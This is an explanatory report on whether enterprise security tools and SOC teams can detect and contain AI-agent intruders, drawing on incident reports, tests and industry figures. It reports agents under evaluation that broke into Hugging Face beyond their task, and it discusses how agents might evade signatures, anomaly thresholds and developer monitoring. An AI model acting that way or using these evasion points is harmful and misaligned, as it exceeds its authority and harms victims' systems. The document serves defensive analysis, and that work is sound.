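# Can ordinary enterprise security detect and contain capable AI agent intruders?

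## What is ordinary enterprise security, and what is an AI intruder?

Enterprise security is the software, staff and procedures a company uses to protect its computers, accounts and data from intruders. Most of it was developed to stop human attackers, who need sleep, fall into habits and can attend to only a few targets at a time. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a long task, largely on its own. Since 2025, AI agents have done most or all of the work in several real intrusions. Anyone who runs a network now has a practical reason to ask whether existing defences can detect such an intruder and cut it off in time.

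Security staff divide their work into prevention, detection and containment. Prevention means keeping intruders out or slowing them down, for example by repairing known software flaws, requiring strong logins and limiting what each account may do. Detection means finding out that an intruder is trying to get in or is already inside. Containment means stopping the intrusion from spreading. No organisation prevents every intrusion, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), starts from the premise that another incident is inevitable and only its timing is uncertain.

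### How one suspicious event travels through a company

Suppose someone logs in to a payroll clerk's laptop at three in the morning with the clerk's correct password, starts a tool that administrators use to run commands on other machines, and connects to a file server. None of these acts is obviously malicious. Nelson and colleagues would call each of them an event, their word for any observable occurrence involving computing equipment, including both software updates and break-ins.

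Sensors make the first record. On the laptop, the sensor is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and can block actions or isolate the machine from the network. Sophos, which sells EDR software, explains in *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* that traditional antivirus programs often miss attacks that leave no malicious file, so EDR also monitors behaviour. Other sensors monitor traffic between machines, and login servers and cloud services keep their own logs.

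A rule or a statistical model then has to turn the record into an alert. Signature matching compares activity with patterns from earlier attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025), a survey of network sensors, found that it detects those attacks accurately. But it cannot recognise an attack that nobody has described yet, and it is poor at detecting intrusions that unfold in stages, because each stage may look harmless alone. Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline of normal activity. On the clerk's laptop, signature matching finds nothing, because the password is right and the tool is legitimate. Anomaly detection based on the clerk's habits would flag both the hour and the tool. It would also flag them if the clerk really was working late with someone from the IT department, and that alert would be a false positive, meaning one set off by harmless activity.

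A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from machines across the company and applies detection rules to them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), explains that staff must reconcile the sources' different log formats, field names and time zones before the system can connect one record with another. The SIEM can then combine the odd login, the administrator's tool and the file-server connection into a single alert that looks much more serious than any of those events alone. If the file server never sent its logs, the SIEM has a blind spot there.

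The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and decides which to investigate. Sorting them by urgency is called triage. Nelson and colleagues advise a quick review to verify that an incident has occurred, followed by an estimate of its severity. They warn against handling incidents in order of arrival, because there are never enough staff, and suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the machine, the data at stake and how far the intruder seems to have got. Here the analyst might ring the clerk, which requires the authority to question colleagues about their behaviour. ASD's ACSC lists that authority, along with knowledge of the company's own network, among the reasons to keep such work in-house. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and a team that has dismissed a hundred of them may miss a real one or get to it late.

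If the clerk was asleep at three, the company has an incident, and a responder moves to contain it by isolating the laptop, revoking the clerk's credentials, and blocking the connection to the file server. Responders could instead leave the intruder connected for a while to see what else is compromised, but Nelson and colleagues caution that such a delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access. Responders may also need a senior manager's approval to shut down a critical service.

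To save time, companies write playbooks, which list the steps and decisions for a given type of incident. People can follow a playbook by hand, or security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can run parts of it, quarantining a machine or revoking a credential within moments of an alert. The software can also mistakenly quarantine a machine that was behaving normally. ASD's ACSC tells executives that a badly tuned SOAR system may significantly disrupt services, and recommends getting a SIEM to alert accurately before automating any responses to its alerts.

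### Why a defence can succeed at one task and fail at another

A company can have all of this and still fail to notice an intruder for weeks. In September 2025, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published a timeline of a 2024 intrusion at a large federal agency. The intrusion was not reported to involve AI. A critical flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing map data, became public on 30 June 2024. On 11 July the intruders used it to enter one of the agency's servers. On 15 July the agency's EDR detected one of their tools there and raised an alert, which nobody saw. On 24 July the intruders entered a second server through the same flaw, which the agency had not yet fixed. The federal deadline for fixing it had not passed. The intruders also spread to a web server, which had no endpoint protection, and to a database server. Security staff call this spread between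 machines or accounts lateral movement.

On 31 July EDR flagged a suspicious file on the database server. This time the SOC responded by containing the server and starting an investigation, and on 1 August the agency used its EDR tool to contain the intrusion.

Prevention failed on 11 July. The detection software raised an alert within four days, but the people monitoring it took almost three weeks to notice the intrusion. That longer period counts as the dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected. Containment took about a day once somebody attempted it. When the agency asked CISA for help, there were further delays because the agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, the agency could not give CISA remote access to the SIEM, and an internal board had to approve installing CISA's sensors. The agency had not rehearsed the plan in a long time,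 and a rehearsal would probably have exposed all three obstacles.

Security software can also contain an intruder before a person detects it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes trials of NodeZero, an automated attack product, on a laboratory network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. In early trials, Defender locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts at credential theft and lateral movement without an analyst's involvement, leaving the researchers almost no attack data to study. Alerts from previous runs had pushed the machines into a high-risk category, which made Defender respond more readily than it seldom would on a real company's network. Still, the researchers had left its automation at the vendor's default setting, so automatic containment is already part of what companies buy.

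For the same reason, a test of a company's defences has to examine each step separately. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how CISA's own specialists attack an organisation at its request and assess its ability both to detect an intrusion and to respond to one.

### What makes an intruder an AI intruder

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the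 United States emphasize planning, deciding and acting without human intervention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a plainer definition that suits most purposes: an entity, powered by a language model, that can plan and act toward goals over multiple iterations.

An AI agent works in a loop. A person or another program gives the model a goal in words. The model makes a plan and calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop continues until the goal or some limit is reached, and it allows an agent that meets an error to try something else. Older automated attacks had no such loop. Botnets and worms run the same routine on every machine they infect, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report for the Institute for AI Policy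 and Strategy, so a single fix or signature can stop all of them at once.

An AI intruder is an AI agent that breaks into or moves through a network without permission and chooses most of its own steps, whether or not a person started it. "Chooses" describes observable behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. *Agents of Chaos* follows the same convention.

This definition excludes much of what newspapers call AI hacking. A criminal who asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email or correct a script, then carries out the intrusion by hand, is still a human intruder. The chatbot may make the attack more competent, but the intrusion still proceeds at human speed.

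In some intrusions, a person directs AI agents that do most of the work. The operator picks the targets and approves a few important steps. In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, for example, agents carried out roughly 80–90% of the operation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes human involvement as limited to critical decision points.

Agents can also attack without being told to. An agent given a legitimate task may break into a system while pursuing it. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving agents, has a category for autonomous action with no adversary behind it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a cyberattack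 from end to end in the real world. It attributed this to agents losing track of their progress and failing to recover from simple errors. Events later that year made the statement outdated.

The registry also sensibly classifies borderline incidents by the authority the agent exercised in the event, whatever the product's advertised maximum. A highly autonomous product may have waited for human approval at every step, while an ordinary coding assistant may have run several damaging commands without approval. General scales of autonomy are less useful here. *Agents of Chaos* cites a scale from 0 to 5 that separates level 2 from level 3 by whether the agent recognises that a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a human. That distinction measures the agent's judgement and doesn't identify who wanted the attack.

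Inside the victim's network, the three cases may look much the same. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that current detection methods are poorly equipped to answer basic questions, including whether activity is agentic or human-directed. This hardly matters at first to the responder with the clerk's laptop, because isolating the machine works the same way whoever is behind the login. It matters more afterwards, because an agent may be working on many machines at once. An agent that the company deployed may also have started inside the network with an account it was given, in which case there was no break-in to prevent.

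### What counts as ordinary

"Ordinary" security means commercial tools, a SOC of limited size and standard playbooks. According to Prinos and Brush, the six tool vendors that Gartner ranks as leaders, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, hold 57.7% of the enterprise market. Two companies that buy the same product can still have different defences, because they may configure it differently. Microsoft's endpoint product alone has more than 100 baseline settings, and Microsoft recommends watching each new policy for 30 days before letting it block anything, in case it blocks software the business needs. A company may run its own SOC or hire a contractor to do it, and many companies handle routine incidents themselves and call in specialists for the rest.

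Ordinary security in 2026 also includes some AI. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that language models in working SOCs usually assist the analysts, and that the defensive systems it reviewed were much more likely than the offensive ones to wait for human approval. So an AI intruder will often face a defence in which a person still makes the decisions.

An AI developer's monitoring of its own models is separate from ordinary enterprise security. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the requests sent to it, across many victims, while a victim sees only what happens on its own machines. Anthropic had this wider view in the 2025 campaign. An intrusion caught this way is poor evidence that ordinary security works. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the developer's advantage to erode as attackers divide their work among several companies' models, so that each provider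 sees only a fragment, or run freely available models on their own hardware, which no provider monitors. If they are right, defense will depend more on the victim's own sensors and staff.

### Three questions for the evidence

Each intrusion or test therefore raises three questions.

1. Did the victim's defences notice the intruder? An alert at the time counts. A trace that investigators dig out of the logs a month later shows only that the sensors were recording.
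2. Did anyone act on the alert? An automatic response counts here as much as an analyst's decision does, but an alert that sits unread, like the one on 15 July 2024, does not.
3. Did the defenders stop the intruder before it reached its goal? Isolating a machine after the data has left it limits further damage, and the intruder has still succeeded.

The federal agency's record on the first two is clear enough. Its software detected the intrusion in four days, and its staff acted after three weeks. The third is harder to judge because it depends on the intruders' goal, which CISA's account does not give. If the intruder is an agent that nobody told to attack, its goal may be even harder to establish, and the best evidence may be in the developer's records, which the victim cannot access.

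## Which signs of an AI intruder can existing tools pick up?

An AI intruder leaves the same kinds of trace as a human one, including files, commands, logins and network connections. Existing tools raise an alert when these traces match the signature of a known attack, fit a rule for suspicious behaviour, or depart too far from a learned baseline. Each method relies on some trait of attackers staying the same, and AI changes some of these traits much more than others.

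### Signatures of known attacks

A signature may be the fingerprint of a malicious file, an internet address or a pattern of bytes in network traffic. Signature matching is old but still widely used. Feng and Sakurai note that Cisco's firewalls run a version of Snort, a signature engine that dates from 1998. Signatures need constant upkeep, because somebody has to find each attack, then write and distribute a signature for it.

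AI makes new code easy to write, so signatures go out of date sooner. Malware that alters itself with each infection existed before AI, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that avoiding signatures used to take specialist skill. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware documented by Google's threat researchers in 2025, which contains an instruction for a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A fingerprint of yesterday's version would be useless today. Addresses also go out of date. Elastic, which sells both EDR and SIEM software, writes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept moving their control channel between public services, which left no lasting address to block.

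Some signatures still work against AI agents. An agent that attacks a well-known software flaw has to send input that triggers the flaw, and a signature for that flaw can match the input whether an agent or a human sends it. Signatures usually fail against zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about when someone exploits them, but that is also true when the attacker is human.

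### Rules about behaviour

A behavioural rule describes an act. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines the rules that three security vendors supply to their customers. One rule, from the EDR product Carbon Black, raises an alert when someone uses a built-in Windows tool to clear a computer's logs, with exceptions for common legitimate uses. Vendors are adding machine learning, but the paper describes endpoint detection as still largely based on rules like this one. An analyst can read such a rule, see why it fired and switch it off if it causes too many false alarms.

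An agent can easily try many variations of a step, so a rule that describes one exact sequence of commands may miss the variation that works. The agent has much less choice about what the step must achieve. To get data out of a second system, for example, it has to read a credential for that system from somewhere and then use it, and a well-instrumented network records both actions.

Elastic therefore recommends writing rules that detect outcomes. It lists four, all of which would also be suspicious if a person caused them: a program that processes data or serves web pages starts a command shell or a downloader; a process gathers passwords or keys; someone then uses those credentials in an unusual way; or a recently created or AI-related program connects to an unfamiliar destination.

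### Departures from a baseline

Anomaly detection software scores new activity by how far it departs from what is normal for an account, a machine or a network, and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Because it needs no description of the attack, it could in principle detect a kind of intruder that nobody has seen before. But according to Feng and Sakurai, researchers have worked on neural-network versions for more than two decades and still find them hard to deploy.

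Software would have difficulty learning each machine's normal activity because it would have plenty of data on a few servers and almost none on the rest. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of a security operations centre at a US supercomputing centre, found that 2.3% of the machines that attackers targeted accounted for 55% of the alerts about attempted attacks.

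An AI intruder that acts quickly should stand out under this method. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the intruding agents took over roughly four days. In a smaller case at the supercomputing centre in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server and immediately began using it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The server set off 1,100 alerts within four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine there over a four-hour period.

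An agent does not have to act quickly. It can wait between actions without boredom or fatigue, and an operator with many targets can let each intrusion run slowly. Human intruders tend to develop working habits that defenders learn to recognise, even when the intruders use only the victim's own administrative tools. An agent's habits may be less consistent, and may change whenever its developer updates the model.

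### The case that existing tools should work

One reason for optimism is that agents have so far intruded in familiar ways. They harvest credentials, raise their privileges and move laterally, as human intruders do, and defenders have spent years writing rules to detect those steps. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new. It therefore recommends traditional defenses: isolating systems that execute code, giving accounts as little access as possible and making credentials expire quickly.

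After Hugging Face and OpenAI published their accounts of the intrusion, Elastic's researchers went through it stage by stage and listed rules in the company's existing products that address each stage. For the entry, they listed rules about data-processing programs that start unexpected child processes, and for the theft of credentials, rules about programs that search files and settings for secrets. More than a dozen others cover the use of stolen credentials against cloud services and Kubernetes, the software that Hugging Face uses to manage groups of servers. Rules about unusual outgoing connections cover the control channel.

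This is decent evidence that defenders already understood nearly all the kinds of activity in the intrusion, but it does not show that the rules would have fired. Elastic worked from public descriptions, without Hugging Face's raw logs, and used mock data to demonstrate how its software would assemble the alerts. The company says it does not claim complete coverage of everything the agents tried, or of agents built to avoid its rules. A customer would also have needed to switch the rules on and feed the right cloud and Kubernetes logs into the SIEM. Someone would then have had to act on the alerts, and in CISA's 2024 case nobody at the federal agency read a valid alert from 15 July.

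A second argument on this side is that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of raising an alert, the chance that *n* attempts raise none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An intruder making twenty attempts goes unnoticed about 36% of the time if *p* is 5%, and 12% of the time if *p* is 10%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling with a similar result, in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because every barrier that forces another attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. An agent that makes thousands of attempts should therefore be likely to raise an alert. But this assumes the attempts are independent. If no rule covers a particular act, the agent can repeat it a thousand times without being noticed.

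### The case that they will not

Mittelsteadt and colleagues made the opposing case in a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They expect a significant gap between how well defenders detect conventional attacks and how well they detect attacks by agents, for three reasons. They mostly use "may" and "could" in giving these reasons, though some observed cases support each one.

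The first reason is adaptability. Repeated behaviour is easier to detect, and an agent that varies its code, tools and tactics repeats itself less. Investigators have seen part of this in the wild, in PROMPTFLUX and in LAMEHUG, malware that got its commands from a language model during the attack. Ukraine's national response team attributed LAMEHUG to Russian state-sponsored attackers in June 2025. Early research on agents' network traffic and the code they submit to GitHub suggests that they leave recognisable patterns. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect these patterns to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks, but nobody has yet measured how long a signature for an agent lasts.

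Their expectation that agents will stay below anomaly thresholds is also a forecast. In the case with the fullest public record, the Hugging Face agents did nearly the opposite. They repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys unsecured. This should reassure defenders only a little, because those agents were trying to score well on a test and had no evident reason to be discreet. An agent that stayed below every threshold would also not have led to a public report.

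The second reason is that attackers can spread one operation over several AI models, vendors and platforms. Attackers used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 together against the Mexican government, and another group gave reconnaissance to a DeepSeek model and the harder work to Claude. This mainly weakens the AI developers' monitoring. The victim's EDR records a command the same way whichever model produced it. An attack from many changing addresses does make detection harder for the victim, because its analysts may fail to connect the pieces. The Hugging Face agents worked this way, through a swarm of short-lived environments.

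The third reason is scale. Skilled intrusions used to be rare because skilled people are rare, and SOCs have relied on that rarity to decide which alerts to examine closely. In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, agents targeted about thirty organisations and kept track of each separately. Simultaneous attacks by agents have therefore been observed, but the claim that there will be enough competent ones to overwhelm triage across whole industries is still a prediction.

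### What the tools missed before AI intruders arrived

The optimistic argument also depends on existing tools catching human attackers reliably, and published tests provide limited support for that. Karantzas and Patsakis (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial products. According to Prinos and Brush's summary, most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. Karantzas and Patsakis noted that customised rules might have changed the results significantly, depending on the experience of the staff who wrote them. The test is five years old, and vendors have rebuilt much of their software since.

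Virkud and colleagues instead measured how many kinds of attack the vendors had written rules for. They used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The version they used listed 191. In October 2022 the rule sets from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic each covered between 48% and 55% of them. Many of those rules were rated low or medium risk, which makes a busy team less likely to act on their alerts. Excluding the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage fell to 25–26%.

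The figures for individual goals bear directly on the claim that agents must do three familiar things:

| Attacker's goal | Techniques in the catalogue | Covered by at least one of the three rule sets | Covered by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising privileges | 13 | 12 (92%) | 11 (85%) |
| Stealing credentials | 16 | 13 (81%) | 6 (38%) |
| Lateral movement | 9 | 5 (56%) | 2 (22%) |

In this snapshot, rules were likely to cover something an intruder did to raise its privileges. They were much less likely to cover lateral movement, although that is the step that turns one compromised machine into a serious incident.

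Negligence does not fully explain low coverage. Virkud and colleagues examined the 53 techniques for which none of the three vendors had a rule. For some, MITRE itself warns that detection would produce many false positives. Others take place where the company has no sensors, such as on social media, or can only be recognised by someone who knows how that particular company works. Coverage can also overstate what a product detects, because a rule labelled with a technique may catch one version of it and miss another. Vendors often gave different labels to the same threat, too. Virkud and colleagues conclude that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect.

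*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 37 vendors' results in MITRE's tests. In these tests, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group on a network where the vendors have installed their products. According to Prinos and Brush, Shen and colleagues found that the products tended to split a connected attack into separate alerts about single steps, none of which gave the software enough confidence to intervene. This matters for detecting and stopping an intruder whose individual steps are ordinary.

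MITRE's latest round of results, published in December 2025, is harder to interpret than earlier ones. The tests imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) says it rebalanced the scoring to favour alerts with enough context for an analyst to act on. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only eleven vendors took part, down from 30 in 2023. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part, so the round did not test three of the market's leading products.

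Sophos advertises that it detected 100% of the 90 attacker activities in that round, but a footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run, for which vendors may adjust their settings. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, reports that Sophos's product raised hundreds of alerts, although some may stay hidden from analysts by default. CrowdStrike's and ESET's products raised only a handful because they merged related alerts into single cases. The analysis also reports that in a separate test made up entirely of harmless activity, the products from Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet each blocked some of it, and that many vendors lacked visibility into devices without security software, such as a contractor's laptop. A product with a perfect detection score can therefore still overwork a SOC and miss an intruder.

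The closest test to an AI intruder is Prinos and Brush's June 2026 trial of NodeZero against Microsoft Defender. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero. One Defender rule against credential theft fired 55 times in trials where NodeZero made 370 attempts, and most of those alerts were reactions to ordinary Windows processes. A rule against remote command execution did better, with 47 alerts for 66 attempts, and many of those alerts were for processes that NodeZero had started. Defender reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the true detection rates may be higher. Even so, the reports came late for responders, with a median delay of between eight and 24 minutes after the matching attack steps.

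Defender's automatic containment was also erratic. On the same laboratory network, with the same settings, it recorded 111 containment events in a test on 18 May and 991 in a test two days later. A company that tested its defences only once could have quite different protection within days.

More results are coming. AV-Comparatives announced in September that 11 of 14 products had passed its annual test (*Toughest Test Yet*, 2026). Field Effect (2026), a security company, says it will take part in MITRE's 2026 round. SE Labs, a British testing company, is running a programme that follows each attack from start to finish and records whether a product noticed it, interrupted it, or noticed it and let it continue. It expects to publish results in January 2027. SE Labs mentions autonomous agents as a reason for the programme, but its testers are imitating known hacking groups.

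### Two alerts in twenty-four thousand

Suppose that the right rule exists and fires. The alert then joins all the others. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, network sensors raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Roughly 0.01% of alerts related to attacks that succeeded. Applied to the two averages, that share gives

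24,000 × 0.0001 = 2.4 alerts a day

134,000 × 0.0001 = 13.4 alerts a day

so between about 2 and 13 alerts a day would matter.

Alerts from successful attacks were concentrated in a few incidents, which made them harder to work with than the 0.01% average suggests. Yang and colleagues measured that figure only in the later period, when 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts belonged to successful attacks. The intrusion into the database server produced 1,101 of them, and two other incidents produced 12 and one. On nearly every day, no alert came from a successful attack, and on one day only one of 24,921 did. An analyst did not recognise even the database intrusion until 7:11 in the morning, though its first alert came at 3:44, two minutes after the intruder got in.

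About 27% of the other alerts recorded real attacks that failed. At least 49% had an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled security scan or an old server with known weaknesses, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Automatic blocking handled 45% of all alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each if all nine worked every day.

When sensors examine millions of events a day, a small change in the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alert, has a large effect. Suppose a company's sensors examine ten million harmless events a day and raise an alert for 0.24% of them, which makes 24,000 false positives. If the rate rises to 0.25%, the company gets another 1,000 a day. Checking these extra alerts at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts, so a company with a team of nine would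 have to more than double it. If the company has two real alerts a day and wants half of all its alerts to be real, it must cut the false positive rate to two in ten million.

Defenders cannot answer a more variable intruder simply by making their tools more sensitive, because a lower anomaly threshold catches more harmless activity along with the quieter activity. Broader rules have the same problem. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in a security operations centre, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' unnecessary work. Practitioners believe such rules catch more attacks, and they are the natural response to an agent that keeps changing what it does. Some of the unnecessary work is easier to reduce, since the study also found that rules caused more of it if they did not limit repeated alerts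 or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones.

Yang and colleagues' figures are limited because they come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude EDR alerts. EDR can also be noisy. Over 20 tests in which NodeZero carried out about 2,400 actions, Prinos and Brush's eight laboratory machines generated about 207,000 alerts, even though no employees were using them.

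Even unlimited staff would not have solved the centre's problem, because four of eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert. Users noticed two of the four, and warnings of the other two came from elsewhere. The intruders had mostly got in through real accounts and then done things that were barely visible on the network, such as taking a few credentials or sending a small number of phishing emails. A careful AI intruder with a stolen password would look much the same on the network.

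Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day, and all three of the later incidents stood out. Three incidents are too few to establish a method, but the result is encouraging and consistent with the merging of alerts in MITRE's latest round.

### When the company has agents of its own

AI agents already at work inside a company make the signs of an intruder harder to detect. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) claims that agents and related tools are now on nearly every endpoint, that employees often install them without asking, and that traditional security controls often miss them. The difficulty is real, but the company was advertising a product for it, so "nearly every" deserves some caution.

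In an ordinary hour, a coding agent running under a developer's login may open command shells, read configuration files that contain keys, install software, query internal services and retry a failed command within seconds. It may do this at three in the morning. The payroll clerk's login in the earlier example looked suspicious because of the hour and the administrator's tool, but neither would be unusual for the agent. If anomaly detection learns its baseline while such agents are running, the baseline will include much of what an intruder does.

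Simpler kinds of automation already cause this confusion. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented. Another 384 addresses inside the centre had set off scanning alerts for no known reason, and some were legitimate scanners and web crawlers that other departments had never mentioned to the SOC. MITRE also dropped one part of its 2025 test round because it was too hard to tell legitimate administrative work from an attack.

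Elastic lists the oddities that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including repeated actions and malformed commands, as clues that an agent is at work. These clues help distinguish an agent from a person, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a hostile agent from an authorised one, which can also lose track of its progress and repeat itself. Elastic recommends treating them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything.

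A company could reduce false positives from its approved agents' routine work by exempting them from the noisier rules, but an intruder that took over one of those agents would inherit the exemption. Elastic suggests reducing alerts from rules about routine acts, such as installing software on machines that exist for that purpose, while keeping the rules about credentials and unusual connections active for every program, including approved agents. This compromise seems sensible, but approved agents would still trigger an alert whenever they read a key they need for their work.

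Valid credentials make the analyst's decision even harder. Once the intruding agents could run code inside one of Hugging Face's data-processing programs, their commands could appear in the logs as coming from a legitimate service account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents carry verifiable identifiers, which would show which agent was acting. An analyst would still need to know whether that agent had a good reason to read the key. That depends on the task its user gave it, which ordinary endpoint logs seldom record.

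## How fast do AI-driven intrusions move compared with defenders?

An analyst can correctly identify a login as hostile but do so too late to stop the intruder from copying data. Security staff measure both how quickly intruders act and how quickly defenders respond.

For the attacker, breakout time runs from first access to first lateral movement. Time to objective runs from first access until the intruder has what it came for, such as a copied database or a set of encrypted servers. For the defender, time to detect runs from the intruder's first access to the first alert, time to triage from that alert to a decision to respond, and time to contain from the decision until the intruder loses its access. The defenders succeed if

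time to detect + time to triage + time to contain < time to objective

If the total is also shorter than the breakout time, the intruder never leaves the first machine and there is much less to clean up. Dwell time covers roughly the first two terms on the left.

Speeding up one step of a company's response may not help if the total response time stays long. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI-assisted investigation that recommends containment within minutes, at a company whose procedures then require a change ticket, a maintenance window and a 48-hour turnaround.

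### What the annual reports measured

The newest annual figures come from three companies that investigate intrusions for customers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives breakout times, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives times to data theft, and the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives dwell times.

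| Measure | Latest figure | Year before | Whose intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes on average | 48 minutes | Financially motivated criminals that CrowdStrike observed in 2025 |
| Time to data theft (Palo Alto Networks) | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | 285 minutes | More than 750 major incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | 14 days at the median | 11 days | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 |

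Attackers can break out of the first machine in half an hour and still go unnoticed for two weeks, so the breakout and dwell times are compatible. The figures also cover different intruders. CrowdStrike's average breakout time leaves out spies, as well as anyone stopped on the first machine, who has no breakout time. Mandiant's median dwell time includes spies and North Koreans who get hired as remote IT staff under false identities. Both groups try to stay hidden, and each had a median dwell time of 122 days. Companies tend to call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when something has gone badly wrong, so neither firm's cases are good evidence about intrusions that a company's own staff dealt with quickly.

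The 72-minute figure applies only to what Palo Alto Networks' own summary calls "the fastest cases". The press text in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies the fastest 25%, so at least three quarters of the intrusions took longer.

Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group's first access to a network and a second group's access to it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the second can start work at any time. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, from Help Net Security, reports that the pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. It requires ordinary automation and some cooperation between criminals,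 but no AI.

How fast a theft appears also depends on whether a report measures the time to its start or its end. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. The intruders first tried to send files out after less than three minutes, but a firewall blocked the connection. Ten seconds later they opened Google Drive, and the upload began just after four minutes. It continued for more than 80 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's timeline, and the company's threat hunters detected the activity before it was complete. A defender who needed half an hour to respond would have lost some files and saved others.

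Companies rarely publish how long their own triage and containment take. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) cites an old industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. A team that met all three, one after another, would take 71 minutes, well over twice the average breakout time. Many teams fall far short of these targets. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, an analyst recognised the database intrusion almost three and a half hours after its first alert. In Mandiant's investigations, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion only 52% of the time. Outsiders told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14%.

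### How much of this speed comes from AI?

Human attackers, rather than AI agents, carried out most of the intrusions behind these figures. CrowdStrike found evidence that some attackers had used agents with minimal human oversight, but not at scale. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

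Average breakout time was already falling before agents could run an intrusion. CrowdStrike's figures are 98 minutes for 2021, 84 for 2022, 62 for 2023 and 48 for 2024. The drop to 29 in 2025 was proportionally the largest. A growing contribution from AI could explain this, but so could the greater use of stolen passwords and legitimate administrative tools that CrowdStrike describes. Palo Alto Networks is more confident that AI has shortened the attack timeline it reports, but its Unit 42 team acknowledges in the full version, *The Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), that much of the AI activity takes place on attackers' own systems, where the team cannot observe it directly.

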